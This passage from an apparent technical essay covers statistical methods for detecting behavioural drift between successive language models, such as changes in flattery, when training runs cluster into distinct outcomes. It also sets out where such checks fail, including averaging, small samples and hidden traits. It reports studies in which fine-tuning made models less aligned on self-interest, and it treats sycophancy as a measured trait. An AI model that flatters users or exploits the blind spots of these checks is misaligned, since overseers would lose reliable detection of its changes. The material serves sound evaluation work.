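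The small sample also makes it hard to recognise an unusual run. Among n runs, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from their mean, because an extreme score also raises the standard deviation. For five runs, the maximum is 1.79, so a limit of two standard deviations can never flag one of them. For three runs, it is 1.15, and the failed Greek model of Kirouane and Petrocheilos is almost exactly that far below the mean of the three. The researchers give a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for the standard deviation, and even this wide interval assumes the scores are normally distributed.

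In an even more extreme case, *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) trained Llama-2 with three extra seeds on data with 40% of the labels wrong. One run's performance did not drop, another's dropped by 11%, and the third's collapsed. A developer could predict very little about a fourth run from the mean and standard deviation of these three.

In general, the probability that n runs all miss a cluster with share p is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see at least one run from the cluster with probability c, a developer needs

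n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

This formula gives 24 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a cluster with a share of 12%, and 143 runs for one with a share of 1 in 48, like that of the single unusual run on CoLA. Choi and colleagues use the same formula to calculate how many runs without a failure are enough to support a claim that a recipe rarely fails. They need 22 runs for a failure rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, 59 for at most 5% with 95% confidence, and 459 for at most 1% with 99% confidence.

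In their experiment, the rule that subtracts two standard deviations from the mean approved 16 of the 36 recipes based on the first five runs of each, but only 11 based on all 59. Failed runs were often missing from the first five, which made the standard deviation too small.

Replacing the standard deviation with a median, as Kim and Choi did, avoids the inflated limit but makes false alarms more likely. Eight null models form 28 pairs. If two of the eight belong to a smaller cluster, 12 pairs span both clusters. That is less than half, so the median over all pairs is still a typical difference within a cluster. If the smaller cluster contains 12% of runs, a sample of eight includes at most two of them about 94% of the time. The limit would then nearly always describe only the larger cluster, and the test would flag unchanged runs from the smaller one. There is no evidence that Kim and Choi's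 null models formed clusters, but with only eight it would be hard to tell.

### Comparing two single runs

Many comparisons use only one run of each recipe. Even if the recipe has not changed, the two runs fall in different clusters with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in one of the two clusters. This probability is about 21% when p is 12% and rises to 50% when the clusters are equally large.

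In the invented example, a threshold of 2.77 standard deviations allows a difference of about 32 points between two runs. The cluster means are 35 points apart, so two runs from different clusters usually differ by more than the threshold. About 20% of unchanged pairs would therefore raise a false alarm, four times the intended 5%. Yet a successor that flatters in 20% of its answers would pass if its predecessor flattered in 5%, because the difference is only 15 points.

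Two runs that agree are weak evidence that a recipe has a single outcome. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful, and then repeated three of the runs with a second seed. All three pairs agreed within their margins of error. For example, two Qwen models trained only on harmful advice gave 12.1 and 12.4 percentage points fewer aligned answers on questions about self-interest than a model trained on correct advice. The agreement across pairs makes frequent large differences between seeds unlikely. But if 12% of each recipe's runs fell in a second cluster, two runs would land in the same cluster 79% of the time, and all three pairs would do so about half the time (0.79³).

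### Switches that affect only a few questions

In the invented example, the test contains only questions on which the two clusters differ. Most tests are broader. Suppose the developer adds questions on which the clusters behave alike, until the original ones make up only 2% of the test. The gap in the overall score shrinks from 35 points to 0.7. If the standard deviation within each cluster is still 1 point, the standard deviation of all runs is 1.03 by the variance formula, so the clusters are almost impossible to tell apart by overall score. The limit is now about 2.1 points above the larger cluster's mean. Even a successor that flattered in every answer to the original questions would score only 1.9 points above that mean (0.02 × 95) and would probably pass.

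Averaging can dilute a change caused by the seed, as it does for one of the Greek models. In a logic task, the model had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that changing the seed lowered the proportion of true statements it recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Its results on false and unknown statements did not change. Averaging over the three kinds of statement reduces the 67-point drop to about 22 points, and averaging again over the benchmark's three subjects reduces it to about 7.5. Someone who saw only the final score might think the model had become slightly worse at everything.

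Kaplan ran into the same problem in a preliminary test of seven alignment traits. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, the model's share of aligned answers fell by about 18 percentage points on self-interest, such as whether it turns down resources that its task doesn't require, but the overall score did not change. If the other six traits had stayed the same, an 18-point change in one would have shifted an equally weighted average by only 2.6 points. The first estimate was based on few questions, and the drop was 12 points in a later test with new ones.

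Even a test of a single trait can miss a change that appears only under certain settings. When it reasoned before answering, the Qwen model for which three quarters of the training advice was harmful gave answers on self-interest about as aligned as those of the model trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave 30 percentage points fewer aligned answers.

Kim and Choi avoided this dilution by using the largest difference for any character instead of the average over all characters. The largest of many noisy differences is high even when nothing has changed, which helps explain limits as high as 22.78 points for one format. None of their fine-tuned models exceeded the limit in any of the 144 combinations of trait, format and model. A lower limit wouldn't have helped, because at every limit Kim and Choi tried, from a quarter of the original to four times the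 original, null models exceeded it about as often as models with a trait.

The fine-tuned models still had their traits. When the researchers banned the characters that a format needs, such as all digits in a list of numbers, the models wrote the name of their trait unusually often in 136 of 192 combinations. No threshold on character rates could have detected the traits, because the rates were the wrong thing to measure.

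### When one limit is enough

A single limit works well if the scores have one peak and are roughly normally distributed. It also works if there are two clusters whose means are close together compared with the spread inside each. Suppose that both clusters have the same standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of all runs is then

σ·√(1 + p(1 − p)·(d/σ)²).

With normally distributed scores in each cluster and a smaller share of 12%, the usual rule with two standard deviations behaves as follows:

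| Gap between the means (d/σ) | Standard deviation of all runs | Unchanged runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05σ | 4.6% |
| 2 | 1.19σ | 5.0% |
| 5 | 1.91σ | 8.7% |
| 10 | 3.40σ | 11.7% |

For a single normal distribution, the rule would flag 4.6% of runs. When the gap is at most two standard deviations, the two clusters merge into one peak and the rate of false alarms hardly changes. But the alarms are unevenly distributed, and at a gap of two standard deviations the rule flags about 27% of the runs in the smaller cluster. The rule's other error is to pass a successor that falls in an empty region between the clusters, which can't happen here because there is no such region. As the gap grows further, the rule eventually flags nearly the whole smaller cluster and passes successors that resemble no unchanged run.

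A score averaged over many test items is the kind most likely to have one peak across runs, provided that the runs' errors on different items are nearly independent, as Jordan found for image networks. Perplexity averages over many words, so the narrow range in *Three-Phase Transformer* may well be a sound noise floor for that measure. But if 12% of runs fell in a separate cluster, the paper's five runs would miss it more than half the time. All five also used the same data seed, so the range leaves out any variation that a new data order would add.

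Also, even if the runs from one recipe form a single peak, the runs from the next may not. When Choi and colleagues trained BERT on 500 examples to detect made-up answers to questions, all 59 runs had an accuracy of at least 0.70. When they used the same training procedure on summaries, the median accuracy was still 0.80, but 5 of the 29 runs fell below 0.70. A successor trained on new data may therefore come from a recipe that often fails, even if its predecessor's recipe never did.

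## Testing for drift when the same recipe has several outcomes

A recipe with two clusters of outcomes needs two limits, one around each cluster. Engineers who monitor factories have the same problem, because a chemical plant may run normally at several temperatures or feed rates, and a single limit wide enough for all of them would miss faults in between. The engineers' methods can be adapted to training runs, such as those of the invented recipe, where 88% of runs flatter users in about 5% of answers and 12% do so in about 40%.

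### Step 1: Find the clusters of the old recipe

The developer retrains the old model several times with an unchanged recipe and new seeds, scores these reference runs on one test, and fits a Gaussian mixture to the scores. This is a weighted sum of normal distributions, one for each cluster:

f(x) = Σ πₖ · φ(x; μₖ, σₖ)

Here f(x) is the density, which is high where many runs score close to x, πₖ is the share of runs in cluster k, and φ is the normal curve with mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. With unlimited reference runs, the invented recipe would give f(x) = 0.88·φ(x; 5, 1) + 0.12·φ(x; 40, 2).

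Since nobody knows which run belongs to which cluster, the usual fitting method starts from a guess. It computes the probability that each run belongs to each cluster, uses these probabilities as weights to recompute the means, standard deviations and shares, and repeats both steps until the fit no longer improves. A different starting guess can lead to a different answer, so it is worth trying several.

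Adding clusters nearly always improves the fit, so the developer also needs a penalty for them. The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L),

where k is the number of fitted quantities, n the number of runs and L the likelihood of the scores under the fitted mixture. The best number of clusters is the one with the lowest BIC. One cluster has two fitted quantities, and two clusters have five (two means, two standard deviations and one share). If 22 of 25 reference runs fall in the larger cluster and 3 in the smaller, with the means and standard deviations given above, the BIC is about 199 for one cluster and 110 for two.

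This step can easily go wrong when there are few reference runs, because they may all miss a small cluster. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) describes the same weakness in industry, where mixture models need data from every operating state before use. A cluster with only one reference run is also a problem, because a standard deviation can't be estimated from one run. The fitting method can then raise the likelihood without limit by shrinking that cluster's spread towards zero. Assuming the same spread in every cluster avoids this.

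Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, simulated data with known groups and counted how often popular methods detected them. The distance between the groups mattered much more than the number of observations. With 20 observations split 90% to 10% between two groups, a standard method detected the groups 92% of the time when their centres were 5 standard deviations apart, but 26% of the time when they were 3 apart. For groups that partly overlap, Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend mixture models or similar methods, with 20 to 30 observations per expected group.

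The two clusters in the invented recipe are so far apart that a few runs in each are enough to detect them. The BERT clusters on MNLI were only 1.86 standard deviations apart in lexical overlap accuracy, so a mixture model fitted to those scores would probably not have detected them.

BIC also tends to miss clusters in small samples. *Latent class bivariate model for the meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy studies* tested BIC on simulated medical studies and found that it usually needed more than 25 studies to detect two classes, but rarely reported a second class that did not exist. If BIC finds one cluster in ten runs, that is therefore weak evidence that there is only one. A result of two is more convincing, unless the scores have a lopsided peak, which two normal curves may fit better than one. The dip test is a useful check because it doesn't assume normal peaks. Pan, Xie and colleagues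 (2020), in *A Robust Infinite Gaussian Mixture Model and Its Application in Fault Detection*, also warn that BIC tends to give noisy estimates of the number of components.

### Step 2: Compare the successor with each cluster

The simplest rule uses the distance from the nearest cluster, in standard deviations:

distance = min over k of |x − μₖ| / σₖ

With a limit of 2, scores from 3% to 7% and from 36% to 44% pass, and everything else raises an alarm.

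Another rule uses the density f. The developer computes −log f(x), which is high where unchanged runs are rare, and raises an alarm if the successor's value exceeds that of 95% of unchanged runs. For the invented recipe, this limit is about 4.2.

| Successor's score | One upper limit (32%) | Distance from the nearest cluster (limit 2) | −log f(x) (limit 4.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | passes | 5, alarm | 13.5, alarm |
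| 5% | passes | 0, passes | 1.0, passes |
| 20% | passes | 10, alarm | 53.7, alarm |
| 40% | alarm | 0, passes | 3.7, passes |
| 43% | alarm | 1.5, passes | 4.9, alarm |

Both rules catch the successor at 20% and the one that has stopped flattering, which the single limit missed. The distance rule wrongly flags about 5% of unchanged runs in each cluster. The density rule also wrongly flags 5% of unchanged runs overall, but it flags about a third of those in the smaller cluster and only 1% of those in the larger. If the smaller cluster's share were 4% instead of 12%, the density rule would flag all of its runs. The distance rule is therefore better for a developer who wants to recognise rare outcomes of the old recipe.

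Either rule can handle several traits at once, but the number of fitted quantities grows quickly. For seven traits, each cluster has 7 means and 28 variances and covariances, so a mixture of two clusters has 70 fitted quantities plus the share, or 71 in total. A developer with 25 reference runs would have to test the traits separately or assume a much simpler pattern of variation.

### Factories with several normal states

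*Multimode Process Monitoring with Bayesian Inference-Based Finite Gaussian Mixture Models* (Yu and Qin, 2008) uses a separate Gaussian distribution for each operating state, or "mode", of a plant. The method computes the probability that a new measurement came from each state, then combines these probabilities into a single index for detecting faults. In three simulated examples, it detected faults better than a standard method that assumes a single normal operating state.

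The probability of belonging to a cluster is not enough by itself, because it only compares the clusters with each other. The successor at 20% is 10 standard deviations from the smaller cluster's mean, but its probability of belonging to that cluster is almost 1 because it is even farther from the other cluster.

*Functional Mixture Regression Control Chart* (Capezza, Centofanti and colleagues, 2024) applied a density rule to real data from car manufacturing. When a machine spot-welds two metal sheets, the electrical resistance over time forms a curve that reflects the quality of the weld. The researchers had 1,802 curves from normal production and 37 from known defective welds. They fitted the mixture to half of the normal curves and set the limit using the other half, so that the limit would not depend on curves used to fit the mixture.

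Two clusters gave the best BIC. The curves in one cluster had a drop in resistance, which occurs when molten metal escapes from the weld. The density rule detected 32 of the 37 defective welds, while two methods that assumed a single normal state detected 18 each (inferred from their detection rate of 48.6%). Part of the improvement came from accounting for electrode wear, since a method that used clusters but ignored wear detected 23.

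False alarms are also common when the model leaves out a normal state. In *Risk-based warning system design methodology for multimode processes*, Wang, Khan and colleagues simulated a chemical reactor that moves between two set temperatures. A mixture model with only these two states put 386 of 800 test points in the most serious alarm class. Adding a third component for the transition between them reduced the number to 186.

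Training runs can also end between two clusters, as the unstable runs in the grammar experiments did. If some reference runs do this, the developer should keep them in the mixture. But the reference should contain only runs of the old recipe, so the developer should not add a component at 20% merely because a successor landed there. Some industrial methods, such as the one in *Incremental variational Bayesian Gaussian mixture model*, add components automatically as a plant's conditions change. If a developer did this with each new model, a series of slightly worse successors could all pass, because each would become part of the reference for the next.

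### Conformal p-values

The limits in the table assume that the fitted curves are accurate. Conformal p-values do not require this. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how to compute them from any measure of how unusual an observation is. The developer fits the mixture on some of the reference runs and sets aside n others for calibration. Then

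p = (1 + number of calibration runs at least as unusual as the successor) / (n + 1).

If the new recipe gives the same distribution of outcomes as the old one, the successor is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 runs, from most to least unusual. The chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5%. This holds even if the mixture fits badly, although a bad fit makes the test less likely to detect a real change.

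The p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration runs. With eight runs, the number of null models that Kim and Choi used for their limit, the minimum is 0.11, so the successor would pass at the 5% level whatever its score. A test at that level needs at least 19 calibration runs. A developer who tests seven traits separately and divides the 5% equally among them needs at least 139.

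The reasoning also requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 results is equally likely. Runs with independently chosen seeds satisfy this if the developer trains and tests them all the same way. The condition fails if the successor is the best of several attempts, or if the developer scored the reference runs with an older version of the automatic grader.

Splitting the reference runs is wasteful when each one is expensive. A developer can avoid splitting them by using a measure that treats all n + 1 runs alike, such as each run's distance to its nearest neighbor. Suppose there are 19 reference runs and a successor that scores 20%. If two of the reference runs score around 40%, they are close to each other and the successor is the most isolated run, so p = 1/20 = 0.05. If only one scores 40%, that run is more isolated than the successor, and p rises to 2/20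 = 0.10.

Bates and colleagues stress that the 5% guarantee is an average over all the reference sets a developer might have drawn. With 30 reference runs, there is a 2% chance that all of them miss the smaller cluster. Every unchanged successor from that cluster would then raise a false alarm, so the false alarm rate would be at least 12%. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter version whose guarantee holds for most individual reference sets, but it detects fewer real changes.

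Combining the p-values of several successors as if they were independent is also wrong, because they all depend on the same calibration runs. With three times as many successors as calibration runs, Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values, has a false alarm rate of about 20% in large samples instead of the intended 5%.

### Step 3: Compare several successors with several reference runs

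If the developer can train the successor more than once, it is better to compare the whole set of new runs with the whole set of old ones. The energy distance between the two sets is

2 · (average distance between an old and a new run) − (average distance between two old runs) − (average distance between two new runs).

With many runs, the energy distance approaches zero only if both recipes have the same distribution of scores. Suppose every run of the new recipe flatters in 9.2% of its answers. The old recipe has the same mean, so comparing means would show no change. But the average distance is about 7.4 points both between an old run and a new one and between two old runs (ignoring the spread within clusters). The distance between two new runs is zero. The energy distance is therefore 2·7.4 − 7.4 − 0 = 7.4.

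The maximum mean discrepancy is a closely related measure that uses similarities instead of distances. Its square is the average similarity between two old runs, plus the average similarity between two new runs, minus twice the average similarity between an old run and a new one. A common measure of similarity between two scores x and y is exp(−(x − y)²/2h²), where h determines how close the scores must be to count as similar.

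A permutation test shows whether such a value could have arisen by chance. Chaibub Neto (2024), in *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem*, gives the standard procedure:

1. Compute the energy distance between the old and the new runs.
2. Mix all the runs together and divide them at random into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the energy distance between these two sets.
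4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 b times, usually between 100 and 1,000.

The p-value is (1 + the number of random divisions with an energy distance at least as large as the real one) / (1 + b). As *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains, exchangeability guarantees the false alarm rate for any number of runs. But very small sets of runs can't give a significant result. Three old and three new runs can be divided in only 20 ways, and swapping the two groups doesn't change the energy distance, so the p-value can't fall much below 0.1. With four runs on each side, the minimum is about 0.03.

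Chaibub Neto points out that the test remains valid with more variables than observations. A developer can therefore describe each run by many scores, one for each trait or even each question, and compare them all in one test. But the test must shuffle whole runs. If the developer shuffles thousands of answers from one old model and one new model, the test will show only that these two models differ, and even two runs of the same recipe nearly always do.

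### Comparing shares

A new recipe may keep both clusters and change only how often runs land in each. If it is clear which cluster every run belongs to, the developer can count the runs in each cluster and compare the proportions between recipes. *Reduce or not reduce*, a guide to planning animal experiments, recommends Fisher's exact test for comparing proportions between two groups. With five runs of each recipe, the difference is just significant (p = 0.048) if one recipe has no runs in the smaller cluster and the other has four. It is not significant if the other has three.

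*Statistical primer* gives an approximate formula for the number of runs needed on each side:

n = [z₁·√(2·p̄·(1 − p̄)) + z₂·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p̄ is their average. For a 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.960, and for an 80% chance of detecting the change, z₂ is 0.842. If the share rises from 12% to 50%, then p̄ is 0.31 and

n = (1.960·0.654 + 0.842·0.596)² / 0.38² ≈ 22.

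The formula relies on a normal approximation. Fisher's exact test is more conservative, and a standard correction raises the number to about 27. Smaller changes take far more runs to detect. The developer would need about 139 runs of each recipe to detect a rise in the flattering outcome from 12% to 25%, even though that rise roughly doubles its frequency.

Counting runs also does not detect changes in the clusters' scores. If the larger cluster's score rose from 5% to 8%, each cluster's share of runs would stay the same, so the developer should also compare scores within each cluster.

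### Step 4: Use barriers to assign a cluster

When no available test separates the clusters clearly, loss barriers can help, provided the developer has the weights of all the models and the successor and the reference runs started from the same checkpoint. The developer measures the convexity gap between the successor and each reference run, takes the median for each cluster, and assigns the successor to the cluster with the lower median.

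This takes little compute compared with training. The BERT interpolations by Juneja and colleagues took about 1.4 GPU-minutes per pair, so comparing one new run with 25 reference runs would take about 35 GPU-minutes at that size. Larger models take longer, but the developer only has to evaluate the interpolated models.

Before relying on the method, developers should check that it works for their recipe. They can leave out each reference run in turn and see whether its barriers to the others place it in the right cluster. Many recipes will fail this check. The largest BERT had no barriers even between runs with very different HANS scores, and RoBERTa's barriers did not form clusters. Even in the favourable case of BERT on MNLI, a run's position relative to the clusters accounted for only about 45% of the variation in lexical overlap accuracy.

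A successor with barriers to every reference run fits no known cluster, but its behaviour may be unchanged. If it was pretrained from scratch, the method can't assign it to a cluster, because the networks' symmetries would probably put barriers between it and every reference run.

### Four possible results

| Result | Example | Did the new recipe cause it? | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cluster as the predecessor | both flatter in about 5% of answers | no sign of a change, though the shares may have changed | test other traits |
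| Another known cluster | predecessor 5%, successor 40% | unclear, since 12% of unchanged runs also do this | judge the model by its score; retrain with new seeds |
| No known cluster | successor 20% | probably, unless the reference runs missed a cluster | add reference runs; examine the new data and procedure |
| Changed shares | smaller cluster rises from 12% to 50% of runs | yes, if the difference is significant and only the recipe changed | fix the recipe, or test every run before release |

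A single successor in another known cluster is still some evidence of drift. That result is about four times as likely if the new recipe raised the smaller cluster's share to 50% as it is if the share is still 12%. How much this should worry the developer depends on what changed in the recipe. A higher share was already plausible if the new training data contain many examples of praise, but chance is the better explanation if the only change was to correct some spelling mistakes.

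### Whether the recipe is to blame and whether the model is acceptable

All four steps compare the successor with what the old recipe produces. They help show whether the change of recipe caused a difference, but not whether the model is fit for use. For example, the distance rule passes a successor that flatters in 40% of its answers, because the old recipe sometimes produces such models too.

This is less of a problem in factories, where engineers build the reference from conditions they already consider normal. In the welding study, Capezza and colleagues included welds from which molten metal had escaped, because ultrasound inspections had found that many of them were sound even though the escape looked like a fault. A developer's reference runs have not passed a similar inspection.

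The developer therefore also needs a fixed standard, chosen before testing, such as a rule that no released model may flatter in more than 10% of its answers. Under this rule, successors at 20% and 40% both fail, and so do 12% of the old recipe's runs. Retraining the successor with a new seed has an 88% chance of solving the problem if it landed in the smaller cluster by chance and the shares have not changed, but it will not help if the new recipe puts every run there. A difference from the predecessor can also be an improvement, as when the predecessor, not the successor, flattered in 40% of its answers.

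Whether a chance switch between clusters counts as drift depends partly on how the word is defined. One view is that it does, because users of the new model experience a real change in its disposition, even if another seed might have avoided it. The opposing view is that drift should mean only a change in what a recipe tends to produce. Otherwise, about 21% of pairs of runs from the invented recipe would count as drift even though the recipe hadn't changed, and developers might search their data for a cause that isn't there.

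If drift means any change in dispositions from one model to its successor, the first view is right, and it is safer to use when deciding whether to release a model. The objection is about blame, and a developer can answer it by reporting the switch as drift and adding that the old recipe produces the same outcome in about 12% of runs.

### When only one full-size run is affordable

For the largest models, a developer may be able to afford only one run of each recipe. The developer can still apply the fixed standard, which requires only the finished model. To learn what other seeds might have produced, the developer has to use a cheaper substitute for full retraining.

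Training many smaller models with otherwise the same recipe samples every source of randomness, including the pretraining seed. But the clusters and the share of runs in each depend on model size, as they did in the Qwen and addition experiments. Training several small sizes might reveal a trend in the shares, but it would miss a cluster that appears abruptly at a larger size. Zhao and colleagues also note that the same seed produces starting weights with no meaningful relation across model sizes. So if a small model lands in the good cluster with a certain seed, that isn't evidence that the full-size model will do so with the same seed.

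Partial re-initialization keeps the full-size model but replaces a few of its layers with random weights and trains it further, as in the Qwen experiment. Each repetition takes much less compute than a full run, but all the repetitions share the layers that were kept, so they can't show how a different pretraining seed would have changed those layers. The further training may also be too short to recover the lost performance. Zhao and colleagues expected from the outset that their data would not restore the original model's full performance on the exam questions. A group of poor runs may therefore reflect incomplete recovery, which would not occur in ordinary retraining.

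Late branching starts from a checkpoint saved during the full-size run and finishes the training several times with different data orders. If the branches start 90% of the way through, ten of them take about as much compute as one full run. They sample only the randomness of the last 10%, and the experiments of Kwok and colleagues suggest that small differences matter most at the very beginning. If the first 1% of training had already determined the run's cluster, all ten branches would end up in that cluster and the recipe would appear to have a single outcome. A developer could add noise to the branches to look for other outcomes, since even networks that were stable under ordinary training noise ended up with barriers between them after larger perturbations. This might reveal that a second cluster exists, but it would not show how often ordinary retraining reaches it.
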